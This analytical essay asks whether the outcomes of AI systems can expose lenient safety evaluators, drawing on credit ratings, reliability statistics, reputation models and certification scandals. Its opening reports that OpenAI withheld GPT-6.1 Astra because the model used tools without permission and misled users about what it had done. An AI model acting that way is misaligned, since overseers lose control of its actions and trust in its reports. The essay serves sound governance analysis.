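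Origo reports that OpenAI had designed the model to work more independently and not to give up easily when it met an obstacle. In tests, it sometimes went too far and tried to use a tool or service without proper permission. It was also more inclined to mislead users about what it had and hadn't done. Saachi Jain, who is responsible for safety systems at OpenAI, said the model did not meet the company's standard for staying within its set limits and permissions. s2pmag, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, adds that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in some internal tests.

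The absence of harm after OpenAI withheld the model doesn't show whether withholding it was right. Suppose one evaluator had put the chance of serious harm in the first year after release at 20%, and another had put it at 1%. If OpenAI had released the model and serious harm had followed, the result would have favoured the first evaluator by 20 to 1. If no serious harm had followed, the result would have slightly favoured the second, who gave that outcome a 99% chance while the first gave it 80%. But both evaluators would expect an unreleased model to cause no harm through release, so the absence of such harm is not evidence for either of them.

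Stronger safeguards create the same problem. If a developer adds them after a warning and nothing bad happens, no one can tell from this whether the safeguards worked or the model was never very dangerous. Here, an examiner can at least switch the safeguards off in a laboratory and see what the model does.

A company with a very low credit grade usually still owes money, so raters can see whether it defaults. Most of S&P's lowest-graded companies defaulted within five years, which made their harsh grades look justified. A low grade may also help cause a default by making it more expensive to borrow. A harsh AI assessment can instead prevent a failure, because a developer who acts on it doesn't release the dangerous model. The record therefore consists mostly of models that somebody judged safe enough to release. A strict evaluator can't point to the disasters it prevented, and a developer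 who resents the delay can always claim that nothing would have happened.

Another examiner with access could still check part of the warning about GPT-6.1 Astra by repeating the tests in which OpenAI says the model overstepped its permissions. Nobody can check the further claim that releasing the model would have hurt people. Later models won't settle that claim either. According to Origo, as of October OpenAI could still train the base of GPT-6.1 Astra further and build new models from it. If those models behave well, OpenAI may simply have fixed the fault.

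### Catastrophes that leave no observers

A clean record can also mislead because observers can't find in their own past a catastrophe that would have prevented them from existing. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that people who use history to estimate the risk of such catastrophes will therefore underestimate it.

Ćirković and colleagues use the example of an eruption like that of Toba in Indonesia, which may have reduced humanity to about 1,000 people some 74,000 years ago. If such an eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a given period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving one, then among 1,000 planets like Earth, about 500 would have an eruption and people would survive on 50 of those. People would also survive on the 500 planets without an eruption, so 550 planets would still be inhabited. Only 50 of these, or one in 11, would have an eruption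 in their past. The true chance of an eruption is therefore 5.5 times what survivors would infer from their planets' histories. This factor grows without limit as the eruption becomes deadlier. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history should give people no confidence about events that would certainly kill everyone.

In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom had already tried to get around the problem. They reasoned that if planet-destroying events were very frequent, almost all civilisations would have arisen much earlier than ours did. The Earth's relatively late formation is therefore evidence that such events are rare, and this evidence doesn't depend on our survival record.

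Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, objects that there was no bias to correct. What people should believe depends on the evidence they have, even if they couldn't easily have had any other. And humanity's long survival is itself evidence that deadly eruptions are rare. Suppose *k* eruptions have occurred in *n* periods and humanity survived them all. If the chance of an eruption in each period is *p*, and the chance of surviving one is *q*, the probability of that history is proportional to

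> *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*) × *q*^*k*

The last factor doesn't contain *p*, so it can't favour one value of *p* over another. The value that makes the history most probable is *k*/*n*, the observed frequency, as it would be for heads in a series of coin tosses. The general model of Ćirković and colleagues contains the same expression. The factor of 5.5 comes from assuming survival before looking at the eruptions, which leaves out the evidence that survival gives about the risk. Thomas argues that the two effects cancel once this evidence is included.

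Thomas illustrates this with a Martian who studies the Earth's geology and whose existence never depended on its volcanoes. She would use the observed frequency of eruptions to estimate the risk, and an Earthling with the same facts has no reason to disagree with her. Thomas expects one step to be controversial, because eruptions affect how many people ever live and philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases.

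Thomas seems to have the stronger argument about estimating a steady natural risk over a long history, but that helps very little with AI, where the history is a few years long and the systems keep changing. Ćirković and colleagues concentrate on natural hazards and say that deep history generally reveals little about man-made ones. The objection also concerns what survivors should believe, and gives no way to catch a lenient evaluator. If an evaluator wrongly called human extinction very unlikely, nobody would be left to point out the mistake. But most of the catastrophes in AI assessments would leave plenty of observers. California's threshold is 50 deaths, and the public would hear about an event of that size, even if people argued for years about its cause.

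### Smaller harms do leave data

The contrast with credit is much weaker for frequent, less severe harms. Public databases now list thousands of incidents. *Whose Risks Count?* links OpenAI to more of them than it links to any company registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission except Alphabet, Google's parent. Official figures exist for a few harms. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of vehicle crash filings, from which an analyst can take the figures directly. An evaluator's judgment that a driverless car would rarely crash could be checked much as a credit rating can, provided the operator also disclosed how far its cars had driven.

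Self-harm among chatbot users is an intermediate case. Developers could publish how many users seek help with suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot responds badly, and this might reveal within a year or two that an evaluator had been too lenient about that risk. For failures that would kill many people at once, complete logs and exact user numbers would still show only that none had happened yet.

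## How many outcomes would it take to tell a lenient evaluator from a strict one?

A clean record rules out some levels of risk. Suppose 20 frontier models each spend a year in use and none of them causes a catastrophe. The chance of such a record would have been about one in a million if each model had a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, and about 82% if each had a 1% chance. The highest risk that is still plausible given the record lies somewhere between 1% and 50%, and school mathematics is enough to find it.

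### The rule of three

Call one model in use for one year a model-year, and let *p* be the chance of a catastrophe in any model-year. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of getting through *n* model-years without a catastrophe is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians commonly reject any value of *p* that would have given the observed record less than a 5% chance. The highest remaining value is the 95% upper bound:

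> *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If 20 models each run for a year without a catastrophe, the bound is 13.9%, so the true rate could still be about one catastrophe for every seven model-years.

For larger *n*, the bound is roughly 3/*n*, because (1 − *p*)^*n* is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small, and e^(−3) is about 0.05. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this "rule of three" to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without some disastrous complication. For 20 models the rule gives 15%, which is slightly too high. It takes about 3,000 clean model-years to bring the bound down to 0.1%, and 30,000 to reach 0.01%.

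An upper bound is a poor substitute for a best guess. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several upper bounds compounds their pessimism. For example, an evaluator who worries about five kinds of catastrophe could get a bound of 13.9% for each from the same 20 model-years, and add them up to a yearly risk of 70%. But none of the five kinds occurred in those model-years, so the bound for any catastrophe is still 13.9%.

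### When hardly anybody defaults

Banks have the same difficulty with their safest borrowers. Pluto and Tasche, in *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios*, suggest using the upper bound to estimate default risk in a portfolio with no defaults. They also pool a good grade's data with data from the worse grades below it, assuming the grades are in the right order. If none of 100 top-grade borrowers has defaulted, the bound is about 3%. If 700 borrowers with worse grades haven't defaulted either, the top grade should be no riskier than all 800 together, and its bound drops to 0.37%.

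The upper bound on the default rate still depends heavily on how much confidence the bank wants. In one of Pluto and Tasche's examples, 2 of the 400 borrowers in a grade have defaulted, a raw rate of 0.5%. The upper bound is 0.52% at 50% confidence when data from the grade below is included, but 2.78% at 99.9% confidence using the grade's data alone. For 20 model-years without a failure, the upper bound on the yearly failure rate is 3.4% at 50% confidence and 20.6% at 99%.

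*Bayesian estimation of probabilities of default for low default portfolios* (Tasche, 2011) reports that banks and their supervisors often argue about which confidence level to use. One way to avoid the choice is to treat every default rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely before updating on the data. For 20 model-years without a catastrophe, this gives an estimate of 1 in 22, or 4.5%. But the starting assumption implausibly implies that half of all models will cause a catastrophe in their first year.

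### Is the risk as stated, or ten times as high?

To catch a lenient evaluator, we need to compare the stated risk with a particular higher one, using the likelihood ratio. This is the probability of the observed record if the higher risk is true, divided by its probability if the stated risk is true.

Let *s* be the stated yearly risk and suppose the alternative is 10*s*. A failure is ten times as probable under the alternative, so each failure multiplies the ratio by 10. Each case without a failure multiplies it by (1 − 10*s*)/(1 − *s*), which is slightly less than 1. After *n* cases with *k* failures, the ratio is

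> 10^*k* × ((1 − 10*s*)/(1 − *s*))^(*n* − *k*)

Suppose we want evidence of 20 to 1. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so we can work out how much evidence an average case provides. If the higher risk is true, a share 10*s* of cases fail, and the average gain per case is

> 10*s* × ln 10 + (1 − 10*s*) × ln((1 − 10*s*)/(1 − *s*))

The number of cases needed, on average, is ln 20, or 2.996, divided by this gain.

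Suppose bonds have a stated default risk of 0.2% a year but a true risk of 2%, a little below the rate at which S&P's B-grade companies of January 2020 went on to default. On average, defaults add 0.02 × 2.303 = 0.0461 per bond-year to the log likelihood ratio in favor of the true risk, and survivals subtract 0.98 × 0.0182 = 0.0178. The net gain, calculated before rounding, is 0.0282 per bond-year. Reaching a likelihood ratio of 20 to 1, whose natural log is 2.996, therefore takes about 2.996 / 0.0282 = 106 bond-years.

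For AI models with a stated catastrophe risk of 0.01% a year and a true risk of 0.1%, the same steps give 0.002303 − 0.000900 = 0.001403 per model-year, so 2,135 model-years are needed.

To convert these to calendar time, assume that a rater has 1,000 such bonds outstanding and that 20 of the models an evaluator has assessed are in use at any one time. Twenty is a high estimate for a single evaluator.

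| | Bonds | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Stated yearly risk | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| True yearly risk | 2% | 0.1% |
| Cases needed for 20 to 1, on average | 106 | 2,135 |
| Failures expected by then | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Calendar time | 39 days | 107 years |
| Cases needed for an 80% chance of 20 to 1 | 213 | 4,280 |
| Calendar time | 78 days | 214 years |

Averages make the method look better than it is, so the table includes the last two rows. After exactly 106 bond-years, two defaults give a ratio of only 15 to 1, and the chance of three or more defaults by then is 36%. The bond figures also assume that defaults are spread evenly through the year and that someone counts them every week.

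With 100 models in use at once, the average wait would fall from 107 years to 21, and with five it would rise to 427. Counting conversations instead of models wouldn't shorten the wait, because the evidence comes from the failures whichever unit is used. Identifying this evaluator as lenient from outcomes alone would take about two catastrophes on average.

A less lenient evaluator would take much longer to detect. If the true risk is 0.1% and the evaluator reports 0.05% instead of 0.01%, it takes about 15,500 model-years and 15 or 16 catastrophes to get 20-to-1 evidence.

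An honest evaluator can't get much credit from results either. Suppose it states a yearly risk of 0.01% per model, and the alternative is 0.1%. Twenty model-years without a catastrophe raise the odds in favour of the stated figure by less than 2%. Raising them 20-fold would take about 3,330 such model-years, or 166 years with 20 models in use.

### What one catastrophe would prove

After a single catastrophe, the odds that the true risk was ten times the stated risk rise tenfold. Someone who had put the chance of such an understatement at 10% would now put it at 53%, because odds of 1:9 become 10:9. Someone who trusted the evaluator more and had started at 1% would end up at only 9%. So two reasonable people could look at the same disaster and disagree about whether the evaluator had probably understated the risk, even before considering whether leniency was the reason.

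Identifying which of several evaluators was lenient is even harder. Suppose five evaluators have each assessed four models and estimated every model's risk at 0.01%. Four of the evaluators are right, but the fifth's models each have a true risk of 0.1%. If exactly one catastrophe occurs, the chance that it involves one of the fifth evaluator's models is 10/(10 + 4), or 71%. In the other 29% of cases, it involves a model from an evaluator whose estimates were correct.

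Even the 71% depends on knowing that exactly one of the five evaluators is lenient. If all five rely on the same few developers for access, they may all be about equally lenient. The catastrophe is then equally likely to involve any of them, and singling out the evaluator it happened to involve would be a mistake. If all five had assessed the same model and given it the same figure, the catastrophe would count equally against each of them.

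### Failures that come together

The arithmetic so far assumes that the models' outcomes are independent. But suppose the 20 models are versions of only four base models, and that if one version of a base fails, all of them do. Then there are only four independent cases, and the upper bound on the yearly risk after a year with no failures rises from 14% to 53%.

Partial dependence also does a lot of damage. If every pair of *n* cases has a correlation of *r*, their average outcome is about as informative as that of a smaller number of independent cases:

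> effective cases = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

With a correlation of 0.05, 1,000 bonds count as only 19.6 independent ones. A million bonds would still count as fewer than 20, because the result can never exceed 1/*r*. The 39 days in the bond example would become roughly five years or more, assuming each year brings new conditions. The calm years before 2007 didn't, because house prices kept rising.

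Correlation also undermines risk figures obtained by multiplying small probabilities. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, discuss a common design in which separate teams write three versions of a program and the computer uses the majority result. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, two versions should fail together only about once in 10 billion hours. But they might fail together once in 10 million hours, and a hundred years of testing would probably not reveal this. The best-known experiment, by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, attribute this partly to some inputs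 being hard for everybody. An evaluator who multiplies the failure rates of two AI safeguards also assumes independence, but an attack that defeats one may well defeat the other.

### A million years of testing

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, use as their main example a flight computer that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a computer fails about once in 10 billion hours, so a test of one copy would take about 1.1 million years to produce a failure, and a test of ten thousand copies would take 114 years.

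Fixing bugs during testing doesn't help enough. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as testers removed its first six bugs. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from this trend that testers would have to remove 23 bugs to make the program reliable enough, and that the last one alone would take 340,000 years to show up.

A system is called "ultrareliable" if it fails less than once in 10 million hours. A model with a catastrophe risk of 0.01% a year would cause, on average, one catastrophe about every 88 million hours of service, so a developer who claims that level of safety is claiming ultrareliability.

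Littlewood and Strigini reached much the same conclusion by a different route. They showed that an observer who knows only that a program has run for some time without failing should give it even odds of running that long again. Even odds of surviving another billion hours therefore require a billion hours without failure first. Large fleets need failure rates this low, because even at one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one over 30 years.

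In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back after two decades, Littlewood and Strigini said their basic message still held, although technical progress had changed some details. For example, fast, cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so doubts about the test set-up itself had become more important. AI developers are largely in this position. They can run many copies of a model at once, but they lack a test that the model can't distinguish from real use.

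A driverless car company can build up a safety record by driving, but this can take many years. American roads have 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) used the rule of three to calculate that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that it was no worse than human drivers. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. To measure a death rate like that of human drivers to within 20%, they would need 8.8 billion miles and 400 years.

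By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It had covered 50 million of those in three months, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, so it probably passed 275 million in early July. But *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell, and died after another car hit him. Counting that death raises the requirement from 275 million miles to about 435 million. Clubic reports that Waymo still doesn't have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

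Even so, Waymo could reach that total within a year. It has more than 4,000 cars on the road, and the public tolerates occasional fatal crashes while the miles accumulate. Nobody would agree to collect a record of AI catastrophes that way.

### Can prior knowledge replace counting?

Engineers can reasonably reply that nobody judges a new aircraft only by waiting for crashes. They also know how it works, how its parts performed in earlier designs, and how much strain it can take. AI evaluators likewise study a model's training, test results and safeguards. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue that it "is better to be candid than conservative". When an event has never happened, they say, analysts should openly include such knowledge in the calculation instead of relying on a cautious bound.

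Prior knowledge can greatly reduce the number of test miles needed. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) uses conservative Bayesian inference, which takes account of what engineers knew before road testing but avoids optimistic assumptions about the rest. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) contrasts a figure of 69 million miles with Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. One way to get the lower figure is to start 90% confident that the cars almost never kill anyone and put the other 10% on a death rate equal to that of human drivers. Miles without a death then only have to reduce that 10% to 5%. If deaths do occur, the conservative method can require more miles than the other methods. In an example with 43 deaths and a stricter target, it requires 10 to 20 times as many.

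With the same starting confidence, an AI evaluator would need about 750 failure-free model-years, instead of 3,000, to show that the yearly risk is below 0.1%. Accumulating those 750 model-years would take about 37 years with 20 models in use.

The 90% needs a basis, and one possible basis is the past success of the methods that produced the system. If a method has worked in 20 cases out of 20, and we knew nothing about it beforehand, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives it a 21 in 22 chance of working next time. That is about 95%, which is far from ultrareliability, and it assumes that someone has verified the first 20 successes. Littlewood and Strigini argue that adding a long test without failures to such a record would help, but not dramatically. Engineers in other fields can also rely on safety margins, since a bridge that holds twice its normal load will hold the normal one. Software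 has no such simple measure of strain, because a rare combination of harmless-looking inputs can make it fail.

Another source is a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) calls for such claims to be explicit, because no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions. Critics can then challenge each step of the argument without waiting for a disaster. But the argument may be wrong, and Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues think experts will inevitably have to judge how likely that is (*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, 2011).

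That judgement can easily matter more than the argument's conclusion. Suppose an evaluator is 99% sure of an argument that the yearly risk is 0.01%, and thinks the risk would be 10% if the argument is wrong. The overall risk is then 0.99 × 0.01% + 0.01 × 10%, or about 0.11%, eleven times the argument's figure. An evaluator who reports only the conclusion has understated the risk by more than the lenient evaluator in the worked example, perhaps without meaning to.

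Prior knowledge can therefore supply much of what counting outcomes can't, but only if the people who provide it are reliable. Relying on them may be reasonable when deciding whether to release a model. But checking an evaluator against a prior taken from that evaluator's own argument is circular, since a lenient evaluator will produce a reassuring argument. The prior has to come from someone else, or from data on how often arguments of this kind fail. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting such data even for mathematical proofs about software, where it would mean counting how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

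## Does the missing record let lenient evaluators last longer than lenient raters did?

When critics accused the credit raters of deliberate leniency towards mortgage securities, the raters replied that leniency would have been too dangerous for them, because their business depended on investors' trust. An AI evaluator could offer the same defence. But a reputation suffers only from what people find out, which gives an argument that lenient evaluators could outlast lenient raters:

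1. Concern for its reputation keeps an evaluator from being lenient only if people would probably find out.
2. People find out when systems that the evaluator cleared go on to fail.
3. Catastrophic AI failures are very rare.
4. So concern for reputation restrains AI evaluators less than it restrains credit raters, and their leniency can last longer.

The claim that catastrophes are rare is the easiest to accept. With 20 models in use, each with a true risk of 0.1% a year, the first catastrophe would come after about 50 years on average. The claims about reputation and exposure are less certain, and economists have studied both for the raters.

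### How much a rater has to lose

Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, modelled the raters' defence mathematically. A single rater grades one complex product after another. Good products always pay and bad ones always default. Only highly graded products find buyers, and the rater earns a fee only from those. Investors don't know whether the rater always tells the truth or is an opportunist that gives whichever grade will earn it more in the long run. The rater's reputation is the probability investors assign to its being truthful, and the better its reputation, the more it can charge for a high grade. If its reputation falls to zero, it also loses its income from other work, such as grading ordinary bonds.

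Suppose an opportunist is grading a bad product. If it gives a high grade, it collects the fee, but the product defaults and everyone knows it lied, because good products never default. If it gives a low grade, it earns nothing from this product but keeps its future income.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows when honesty is profitable. The fee is $100, one complex product in ten is good, and a dollar in the next period is worth 80 cents today. A steady income that starts next period is then worth four times its amount per period (0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 and so on). An honest rater expects $10 a period from complex products, which is worth $40 today, so it gains more by lying for $100. If it also earns $15 a period from other work, lying would lose it 4 × $25, or $100, which is just enough to keep it honest. In this example, at least 60% of an honest rater's income has to come from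 other work.

Mathis and colleagues prove that reputation keeps a rater accurate only if a large enough share of its income comes from sources other than complex products. If complex products are a major source of income, the rater is lenient at least some of the time, and once its reputation is good enough, it is lenient every time. It may go through cycles of building trust with accurate grades and then exploiting that trust with lenient ones. In partial support of their prediction, they found that the share of subprime mortgage securities graded AAA had risen over the previous eight years, other things being equal. Raters whose models were getting worse would have produced the same trend, so this evidence doesn't show whether the leniency was deliberate.

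In this model, an AI evaluator with no other business would have little to lose. A big accounting firm that assessed a few AI systems on the side could lose a lot, but only if a scandal over one of those systems drove away its other clients. *Believe Only What You See* (Elamin, 2012) gives a reason to doubt that those clients would leave. After the crisis, Moody's revenue from structured finance fell steeply, but its revenue from rating companies, banks and governments dipped only slightly and was rising again from 2008.

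Elamin also thinks that Mathis and colleagues give reputation too much credit. In their basic model, bad products always default, so every lie is exposed. When they changed the products so that outcomes no longer revealed a lie, the rater always lied. Verdicts about AI catastrophes are much closer to this second case.

### Trusting customers and good times

Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, allow for bad investments that usually turn out fine. Their rater receives a signal that an investment is good or bad, and the signal is right with probability *e*. Good investments never default, while bad ones default with probability *p*. If the rater gives a good grade after a bad signal, it therefore risks exposure with probability *e* × *p*. It inflates the grade if

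> fee > *e* × *p* × value of its reputation

If a rater's signal is right 90% of the time and bad investments default 20% of the time, a rater that lies has an 18% chance of being exposed, and a reputation worth more than 5.6 fees keeps it honest. In a boom, bad investments might default only 5% of the time, and the reputation would have to be worth 22 fees. For an AI model with a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, an evaluator's reputation would have to be worth about 1,100 fees.

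Bolton and colleagues also expect booms to make leniency more tempting, because more investors take grades at face value in good times, when checking seems less necessary. These investors might be pension fund managers, whose pay hardly depends on how the investments turn out. In the model, the more of them there are, the more a good grade is worth to the seller and the more the rater can charge for it.

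They also find that raters are more lenient towards large or repeat customers. This is worrying for AI, because the few frontier developers are all large, repeat customers. A second rater can make matters worse, since the seller can consult both and publish the better grade. If the seller pays in advance whatever the verdict, raters in the model have no reason to inflate grades, but sellers can still hide bad grades unless the law forces them to publish every one. A rater that has already been paid may also work less carefully.

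The model assumes that after a default investors can tell for certain whether the rater lied. Bolton and colleagues call this assumption "somewhat extreme", and it is more extreme for AI. After one catastrophe, people can't tell whether the evaluator was lenient, unlucky, incompetent or deceived, so a lenient evaluator is even less likely to be exposed than the model implies.

### Exposure without a failure

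People can also catch a bad grade before anything fails. Anyone can look up a company's accounts and projects and judge whether its bond deserves an A, and analysts do this for a living. But the prospectus of a mortgage security often gave only general facts about the loans behind it. Elamin thinks this difference is why the same raters did a decent job on corporate bonds and a terrible one on structured products.

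He makes the point with a game that repeats forever. Each period, a firm with a good or bad project decides whether to pay for a rating, the rater learns whether the project is good and announces a grade, and investors decide how much to lend. If investors can never check the grade, the rater can't be truthful in every period, however much it cares about the future. A false grade earns it more today and doesn't reduce its future income, because nobody ever learns that the grade was false. But if there is a fixed chance, however small, that somebody will verify the grade and publish the result, a patient enough rater will tell the truth. The less patient the rater is, the higher that chance has to be, and a very impatient rater lies even if someone checks every grade.

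Leniency can therefore be exposed without failures. In 2005, Wachovia analysts criticised S&P's correlation assumption without evidence from a wave of defaults. Market prices can also help expose leniency. *Credit Ratings and Market Information* (Piccolo and Shapiro, 2022) shows that a rater has more reason to be accurate when investors trade credit risk on good information, because the price makes the rater's errors easier to see. From 2006, the ABX indexes provided some of this price information for mortgage securities.

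There is no comparable price for the risk of an AI catastrophe, and much of the evidence behind the verdicts is secret, like the material that Anthropic redacted from METR's work. An outsider trying to check a verdict is therefore in much the same position as an investor in a mortgage security. If someone else re-examined a sample of an evaluator's cases, outsiders could check its verdicts without waiting for a disaster.

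### What chance of exposure makes honesty pay?

A simple repeated game quantifies the temptation to be lenient. An honest evaluator earns *f* a year, and a lenient one earns an extra *g*. A dollar next year is worth *d* dollars today. Each year there is a chance *q* that someone exposes the leniency, which puts the evaluator out of business.

A year of leniency brings in *g*. It also puts at risk all honest income from next year onwards, which is worth *fd*/(1 − *d*) today. Honesty pays if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

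> *q* × *fd*/(1 − *d*) ≥ *g*, or equivalently *q* ≥ *g*(1 − *d*)/(*fd*)

The threshold is the same whether the plan is to be lenient once or every year. Elamin's cutoff for how often someone must verify a rater's grades has the same form.

Suppose an evaluator earns $1 million a year honestly and $200,000 more by being lenient, with *d* = 0.9. Its future honest income is worth $9 million today. The threshold is $200,000 divided by $9 million, or about 2.2% a year.

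Suppose the evaluator has cleared ten models, each with a true catastrophe risk of 0.1% a year, and only a catastrophe can expose its leniency. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is 1 − 0.999^10, or about 1%. That is less than half the threshold, so leniency is more profitable than honesty. A rater with 1,000 bonds that default at 2% a year instead of the stated 0.2% would almost certainly be found out within the year, so honesty would clearly be more profitable.

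The result for AI depends heavily on the numbers, though. This table shows how many models the evaluator would need to have in use before honesty paid:

| Extra income from leniency | Value today of a dollar next year | Yearly chance of exposure needed | Models needed at 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.90 | 0.6% | 6 |
| 20% | $0.97 | 0.6% | 7 |
| 20% | $0.90 | 2.2% | 23 |
| 20% | $0.80 | 5.0% | 52 |
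| 100% | $0.90 | 11.1% | 118 |

With ten models in use, an evaluator that gained only 5% from leniency would do better to be honest, as would one that cared a great deal about the future. The bottom row describes an evaluator that could double its income by being lenient, perhaps because only lenient evaluators get a second contract.

The game assumes that the evaluator cares only about money and knows the true risks, that its income never changes, and that the models fail independently. It also assumes that a catastrophe always exposes a lenient evaluator and never ruins an honest one. If people blamed leniency for only half of all catastrophes, the 1% would fall to 0.5%. If a catastrophe ruined any evaluator who had cleared the model, honesty would protect an evaluator only by keeping dangerous models out of use. These assumptions about catastrophes make the chance of exposure look higher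 than it is. The game also assumes that only a catastrophe can expose leniency, which makes the chance look lower than it is and may well be the least realistic assumption.

### Needless strictness stays hidden too

An evaluator can also err by calling a harmless model dangerous, and if the model is withheld, as GPT-6.1 Astra was, nobody learns what it would have done. Mariano (2008), in *Do Reputational Concerns Lead to Reliable Ratings?*, describes the same problem with credit ratings. A project's outcome shows whether a good rating was right, but a project with a bad rating gets no money and so has no outcome to check. A monopoly rater that is unsure of its own judgement may therefore give a bad rating even when all its information favours the project, because a mistaken bad rating does little harm to its reputation.

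In Elamin's game, punishing failures can make a rater too strict. Suppose investors can't verify grades, so they abandon the rater the first time a project with a high grade defaults. This can keep the rater honest for a while. But even good projects sometimes default, so investors eventually abandon an honest rater that had bad luck. A rater that cares a lot about the future also starts giving low grades to good projects, since a low grade can't end its business. If a government barred every evaluator whose cleared model later caused a disaster, it would give cautious evaluators the same reason to clear nothing.

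A strict evaluator therefore can't prove its worth by outcomes, but it may be able to prove its independence in other ways. Fulghieri, Strobl and Xia (2013) study unsolicited ratings, which a rater publishes without the issuer's request. In their model, an unfavourable unsolicited rating improves the rater's reputation by showing investors that it resists inflating ratings. AI evaluators could likewise publish critical reports on models without being asked to assess them. But raters in the model also use the threat of bad unsolicited ratings to charge issuers higher fees. Harsh reports would also show only that an evaluator was willing to be harsh, not that its judgments were accurate.

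Both errors are hidden, but evaluators face more pressure to avoid being too strict than too lenient. A developer that thinks a verdict is too strict has the knowledge of its model and the money to contest it, but members of the public at risk from a verdict that is too lenient usually have neither. When the developer pays the evaluator, leniency can also bring in more work, which needless strictness rarely does.

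### Credence goods

In 1973 the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni coined the term "credence goods" for goods whose quality the buyer can't judge even after using them, because the buyer has to take the seller's word. One of their examples was removing an appendix. The patient feels the same afterwards whether the appendix was diseased or healthy, so a surgeon can sell unnecessary operations without patients noticing.

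An assessment that a catastrophe is very unlikely is a credence good, meaning that almost no one who relies on it can tell, even afterward, whether it was accurate. A year without a catastrophe looks the same to the customer whether the true risk was 0.01% or 1%. A rating on a risky company's bond is easier to check, since an investor who buys enough such bonds eventually learns something about the ratings from the defaults.

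Experts can still judge a credence good. A pathologist, for example, can examine a removed appendix and see whether it was diseased. How long a bad surgeon or a lenient evaluator lasts therefore depends on whether anyone pays for an expert examination and publishes the result.

### Breast implants and the Boeing 737 MAX

Two product safety scandals give some idea of how long weak certification can last. European rules required the French breast implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) to have a certifier approve its quality system. PIP chose and paid the German firm TÜV Rheinland, which approved the system in 1997. From about 2001, PIP filled most of its silicone implants with a cheap industrial gel not approved for medical use. In a 2017 judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union recorded that TÜV Rheinland made eight announced visits between 1998 and 2008 and never inspected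 the business records or had the implants examined. PIP's staff hid the evidence before the inspectors arrived.

French surgeons gradually noticed that PIP's implants ruptured unusually often. Implants of every make sometimes rupture, so no single case proved that PIP's were faulty. In March 2010 the French medical regulator inspected the factory, found the unapproved gel and stopped sales. By then the deception had lasted about nine years, and women all over the world had received the implants.

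The 737 MAX took much less time. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the aircraft in March 2017, after leaving much of the checking to Boeing's employees. A false reading from a single sensor could make the plane's new flight-control software push the nose down repeatedly. On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air flight crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people. The FAA sent pilots a warning but let the planes keep flying, although it estimated a few weeks later that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed, killing 157. Other countries grounded the aircraft, and the FAA followed on 13 March, two years after certifying it.

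| Case | Weak approval began | Exposure | Approximate duration | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage ratings | 2003 to 2005 | 2007 | 2 to 4 years | Missed mortgage payments, market prices |
| PIP implants | 2001 | March 2010 | 9 years | Reports of ruptures, then an inspection |
| Boeing 737 MAX | March 2017 | March 2019 | 2 years | Two crashes |

The two cases show how long a wrong approval can stand, but the certifiers may not have been lenient in the strict sense. PIP deceived TÜV Rheinland, and French courts disagreed for years about whether the certifier had also been negligent. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software.

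The difference between nine years and two probably comes from the kind of failure. Nobody can overlook an airliner crash, and flight recorders preserve evidence of what happened. Hundreds of 737 MAXs were also flying every day, so a fault that could cause a crash soon caused one. An AI catastrophe would be just as visible, but the chance of one in any given year may be far smaller. After the Lion Air crash, authorities let the aircraft keep flying until a second one crashed. If they are as slow to draw conclusions from a first AI catastrophe, a lenient evaluator might survive that too.

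### Evaluators who don't work for money

The argument about persistence treats evaluators as businesses, but METR takes no payment for its evaluations and the UK AI Security Institute is a government body. In the repeated game, an evaluator that gains nothing from leniency has no reason to be lenient, even if exposure is impossible. This objection is good but incomplete, because leniency can bring access to the labs instead of income, and a government that wants its AI industry to grow may put some pressure on its own institute. Evaluators can also have motives to be too strict, since people who join a safety organisation because they fear AI may overestimate the danger without anyone noticing.

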